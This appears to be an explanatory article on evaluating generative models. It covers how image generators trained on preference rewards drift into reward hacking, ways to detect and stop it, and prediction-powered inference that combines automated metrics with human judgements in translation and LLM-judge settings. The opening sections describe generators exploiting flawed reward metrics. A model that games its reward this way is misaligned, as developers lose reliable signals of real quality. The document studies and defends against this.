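Arena's visitors then judged the images in blind comparisons. The original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1132.8, the version without detectors 1190.3, and the averaged version 1202.1. On Arena's scale, the averaged version's 69-point lead over the original means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that people prefer the images produced with the combined reward. The 12-point gap between the averaged version and the one without detectors is within the margin of error, and the researchers didn't enter the veto generator on its own, so the votes don't show whether the penalty helps.

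A detector also covers only the faults someone thought to look for. Hong and colleagues tried a broader one, a vision-language model whose prompt they tuned on about 200 images labelled as faulty or not. It picked the image without faults in 80% of their test pairs. When they used it alongside HPS to train the smaller Janus-Pro, GPT-4o's scores for the model's images rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for realism but fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for visual appeal.

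### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also watch a metric that they don't use in training and stop when it falls, but this check is useful only if the metric makes different mistakes from the reward. It worked for Liu and colleagues, whose PickScore curve stalled while the generator was developing faults. But in the Pref-GRPO table, PickScore and ImageReward both rose after training on HPSv2, while UniGenBench and GenEval fell. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 all learned from people's choices between images, so they may all score bright colours too highly.

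Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used disagreement between metrics as the warning sign. When they trained a generator only on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, its CLIP score had risen by 7.3% at step 400, while a human-preference score had fallen by 4.4%. A generator trained on HPS beat the original generator's HPS score for 88.3% of prompts, but beat it on all four metrics at once for only 8.0%, close to the 6.3% expected if each metric independently had an even chance of improving.

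Their own method sets a separate target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores among 50 sample images. They argue that earlier methods caused reward hacking by using one target C for every prompt and minimising C − R, where R is the reward. But C is a constant, so changing it doesn't change the direction of training. Separate targets may help because training can stop when it reaches them. The system also uses GPT-4o to check for early signs of collapse during training. If it finds any, it drops the metric responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

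Ten annotators compared the final images on 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's 76% of the time, and to those of six other training methods 61% to 80% of the time. The method scored 17.1% on the test of beating the original on all four metrics, but the human comparison is more convincing because the method had used those metrics in training.

Another precaution is to limit how far training can move the generator from its starting point. Liu and colleagues found that such limits made training more stable and delayed reward hacking, but didn't prevent it.

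None of these image studies collected fresh human judgements during training to correct the reward. The best-of-n example suggests why doing so should help. When n is 1,000, about 63% of the chosen outputs have the flaw, so a rater who looked at ten of them would almost certainly see it, whereas 200 random outputs would probably not include it. Developers could also use human judgements only to decide when to stop training. With 200 comparisons between the current generator and an earlier one, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a clear decline but not a slight one. They would have to repeat the check during training because new flaws might appear.

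## How can an imperfect metric be combined with human judgement?

A small set of human judgements gives an unbiased but imprecise comparison of two systems, while a metric's comparison is precise but may be biased. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) found that the results of metrics and human evaluations matched on only about half of the system pairs examined. In about 30% of comparisons, the metric showed a significant difference but the human evaluation did not.

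In prediction-powered evaluation, the developer scores every output with the metric, has people judge a random sample, and uses their judgements to correct the metric's bias. The statistical method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). *Prediction-Powered Inference* shows how to compute valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the program that makes the predictions.

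### Correcting the metric with a sample

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao and colleagues adapt the method to comparisons between two systems. For each text, let dₕ be the human score of system A's translation minus that of system B's, and let dₘ be the same difference in metric scores. People judge L texts, and another U texts have only metric scores. The estimate of A's true lead is

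δ̂ = (λ/U) Σ dₘ + (1/L) Σ (dₕ − λdₘ)

The first sum runs over the unjudged texts and the second over the judged ones. The weight λ sets how much the metric counts. At λ = 0, the formula gives the human average alone. At λ = 1, it gives the metric's average on the unjudged texts, corrected by the gap between human and metric scores on the judged ones.

If the judged texts are a random sample, dₘ has the same expected value, μ, in both groups. If the true human lead is δ, the expected estimate is λμ + δ − λμ = δ for any λ the developer fixes in advance. For example, if the metric gave A ten undeserved points on every text, the average of dₘ would rise by ten in both groups and the error would cancel.

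Suppose people judge five texts, and the metric gives A an average lead of 6 points on 1,000 others:

| Judged text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difference, dₕ | 12 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Metric difference, dₘ | 18 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 10 |

With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (4 − 10) = 0, because the metric overrated A's lead by 6 points on the judged texts. The formula can also be rearranged to start from the human average:

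δ̂ = human average + λ × (metric average on unjudged texts − metric average on judged texts)

A led by 10 points on the metric for the judged texts but by only 6 for the others, so the judged sample probably happened to favour A. A's lead of 4 in the human judgements is therefore probably too high as well. With λ = 0.5, the corrected estimate of A's lead is 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = 2.

The best λ is the one that makes the estimate least variable. For a fixed λ, the variance is

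Var(δ̂) = λ²(1/L + 1/U) Var(dₘ) − (2λ/L) Cov(dₕ, dₘ) + Var(dₕ)/L

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(dₕ, dₘ) / [(1 + L/U) Var(dₘ)]

In the example, the covariance is 20 and the variance of dₘ is 40, so λ* is 20 / (1.005 × 40), or about 0.5. The formula adjusts for scale, so people can score from 0 to 100 and the metric from 0 to 1.

### How many judgements the metric saves

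Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(δ̂) = [Var(dₕ)/L] × [1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)]

where ρ is the correlation between dₕ and dₘ. The first bracket is the variance of the human average alone. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the standard error falls from 2.83 to 2.45, although five texts are far too few to rely on in practice.

When U is much larger than L, the second bracket is close to 1 − ρ². Matching this precision with people alone would take L/(1 − ρ²) judged texts, so the metric reduces the number of human judgements needed by a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is 9%, so 91 judged texts with the metric give the same precision as 100 without it. With a correlation of 0.6 the reduction is 36%. Four unjudged texts for every judged one already give 80% of the possible reduction, so scoring more texts with the metric adds little.

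The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so a metric that tends to favour the worse translation can also help. A correlation of −0.6 saves as much as one of 0.6, while a metric whose differences are uncorrelated with people's saves nothing. When the correlation is negative, the best λ is negative too. If the metric then gives A an unusually large lead on the judged texts, the sample was probably unfavourable to A, and the formula raises the human estimate.

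### Savings in machine translation

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 1,098 to 1,955 texts that people had already scored for every system. They treated the average human score over all the texts as the true score. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples, keeping the human scores for 20 to 200 texts and hiding them for another 800.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA, the LLM judge, contained it about 30% of the time. They were very narrow, but many were centred on the wrong value. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with human scores contained the true value close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than those based on human scores alone.

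The researchers defined the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio to compare metrics. It is the squared correlation between dₕ and dₘ across texts, calculated for each pair of systems and then averaged. A ratio of 0.10 means the metric saves about 10% of the human judgements. The table shows the best metric on each dataset. The system-level correlation compares the systems' average metric scores with their average human scores.

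| Dataset | Best metric | Saving ratio | System-level correlation | BLEU's saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 | 0.94 | 0.013 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.99 | 0.016 |
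| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.92 | 0.043 |

On Japanese–English, CometKiwi-XXL reproduced human scores for whole systems almost perfectly but saved only a tenth of the human judgements. A system's score is an average over many texts, which cancels most of the metric's random errors, but the saving depends on predicting which texts one system translates better than another. GEMBA ranked third of 35 metrics on that dataset by soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of how well metrics rank systems, but 16th by saving ratio.

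These savings are modest. Suppose a developer would need 400 judged texts, and the metric reduces this by 12%, to 352. That spares people 96 translations, or roughly one and a half to two hours of work at the speeds Zouhar and colleagues measured for professional translators.

The saving ratio is theoretical, so the researchers also counted how many judged texts a statistical test needed, with and without each metric, to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Across metrics, the number of texts saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

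Having people judge both systems on the same texts can matter more than the choice of metric. Using different texts for each system more than doubled the variance of the combined estimate on English–German, but increased it by only 11% to 12% on the two 2023 datasets.

Newer judges may save more. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 on PDP, the correlation between human and metric differences pooled over all systems. Squaring this gives 0.54, which probably overstates the saving, because PDP is also higher when a metric identifies which systems are better on average. CometKiwi's PDP on English–Chinese was 0.600, which squares to 0.36, about twice its saving ratio of 0.186.

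### Small samples and reused judgements

With the best λ, the combined estimate is never less precise than the human one. But developers have to estimate λ from the same scarce judgements that made them want a metric in the first place. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when the error in λ costs more than the metric contributes. For normally distributed data and a very large number of unjudged texts, the metric helps only if

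|ρ| > 1/√(L − 2)

A metric whose correlation with human judgement is 0.3 is worth using only with at least 14 judged texts, and one whose correlation is 0.1 only with more than 102. BLEU's saving ratio on English–German corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, so a developer with fewer than about 79 judged texts would do better to ignore BLEU.

As in AutoMetrics, a useless metric can also look good by chance when there are few judgements. With 20 judged texts, it would show a saving ratio of about 0.05 on average. A developer should therefore choose the metric using earlier data, and shouldn't fit or tune it on the judged texts used for the correction. A metric fitted to those texts would match human judgements more closely on them than on other texts, so the correction would be too small.

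Mani and colleagues show that using the same judgements to estimate λ and the lead can also bias the estimate of the lead and make its confidence intervals too narrow. The proof that this estimate is unbiased assumes a fixed λ, but an estimated λ depends on the sample. They propose cross-fitting, in which the developer estimates λ on half of the judged texts and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, but each λ now comes from half as many judgements, so with a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 28 judged texts instead of 14.

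Gao and colleagues, who didn't use cross-fitting, measured the effect of small samples by simulating two equally good systems. The test they used should wrongly declare one system better 5% of the time. With 20 judged texts and a correlation of 0.7, the test did so 10.4% of the time for normally distributed data and 12.3% for data with more extreme values. When they gave the test the true variances and covariance, the rates fell to 4.8% and 4.1%, so most of the excess came from estimating these quantities.

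They recommend a permutation test for small samples. Like the test behind soft pairwise accuracy, it randomly reverses which system leads on each text and counts how often A's overall lead is at least as large as the one observed. This version first subtracts the metric's average difference, so that the metric's bias doesn't matter, and re-estimates λ after each round of reversals. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around their averages. In the simulations, its error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.1%. However, it detects fewer real differences than the ordinary test, especially in small samples.

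Many developers would prefer to keep collecting judgements until it is clear which system is better. Deriu and colleagues used a Bayesian model to do this. They collected human ratings in batches and stopped rating each pair of systems once the difference between them was significant. This took about half the usual number of ratings and gave the same outcome as a full human evaluation in 95% of cases. Some of the saving probably came from stopping early on easy pairs, which can be done without a metric.

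Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if a developer uses the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data, because each check is another chance to be misled by noise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid no matter when the developer stops. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the related case where earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

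### Which people and which texts

The correction is reliable only for texts like the judged ones. Suppose a drug company's metric overrates system A's lead by 2 points on short leaflets and by 8 on long ones, and the company has equal numbers of each. If its translators judge only short leaflets, the correction with λ = 1 subtracts 2 points, although the average error is 5. The estimate is still 3 points too high, and a narrow interval makes it look reliable. Judging a random sample of all the leaflets would avoid this bias.

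The sample of human judgements also has to cover outputs from both systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not hold equally well for two models, which makes comparing models more fragile than scoring one. When a developer releases a new version, human judgements of the old version's outputs can't show whether the metric overrates the new one.

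The method corrects the metric towards the raters' judgements, so if crowd workers miss factual errors in confident answers, the combined estimate will miss them too. Gao and colleagues leave disagreement among raters out of their model, so their intervals show how much the result might change with other texts, but not with other raters.

Noisy ratings also limit the saving. If random rating errors account for half of the variance in dₕ, even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would have a squared correlation of only 0.5, so it could save at most half of the judgements. Averaging several ratings for each text would raise the correlation, but the extra ratings would also cost money.

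*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method from translation to search engines. There, people label single documents but the score describes a whole page of results, so the paper reformulates the estimator to connect the two levels.

### When the judge is no better than the model

A judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates can save only a limited share of human labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) consider tasks in which each output is either right or wrong and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. They prove that, if the judged items are a random sample and the estimate of the model's success rate must be unbiased, no method can save a larger share of the labels than the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

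They then prove that this squared correlation is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it scores.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, so the squared correlation is 0.44 and the saving is 44%. If it catches only five of the wrong answers and rejects five right ones, the saving falls to 20%. A judge that approves everything is also right 90 times, but it saves nothing because its verdicts never vary.

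The limit is looser for a better judge. One that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. More elaborate sampling might help somewhat, but in their tests the savings rarely exceeded the limit for the strongest models.

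They also calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the savings, but not above half for the strongest models. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models developers use.

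The limit of one half doesn't apply to translation scores from 0 to 100 or, often, to preference votes. A chatbot that wins half its comparisons has a success rate of 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. But the judge may still save few human votes. If it also picks each side half the time and agrees with people at a rate a, its votes have a correlation of 2a − 1 with theirs. Prolific's predictors matched about 66% of people's choices in the HUMAINE study, which gives a correlation of 0.32 and would save about 10% of the votes. Saving half of them would require about 85% agreement.
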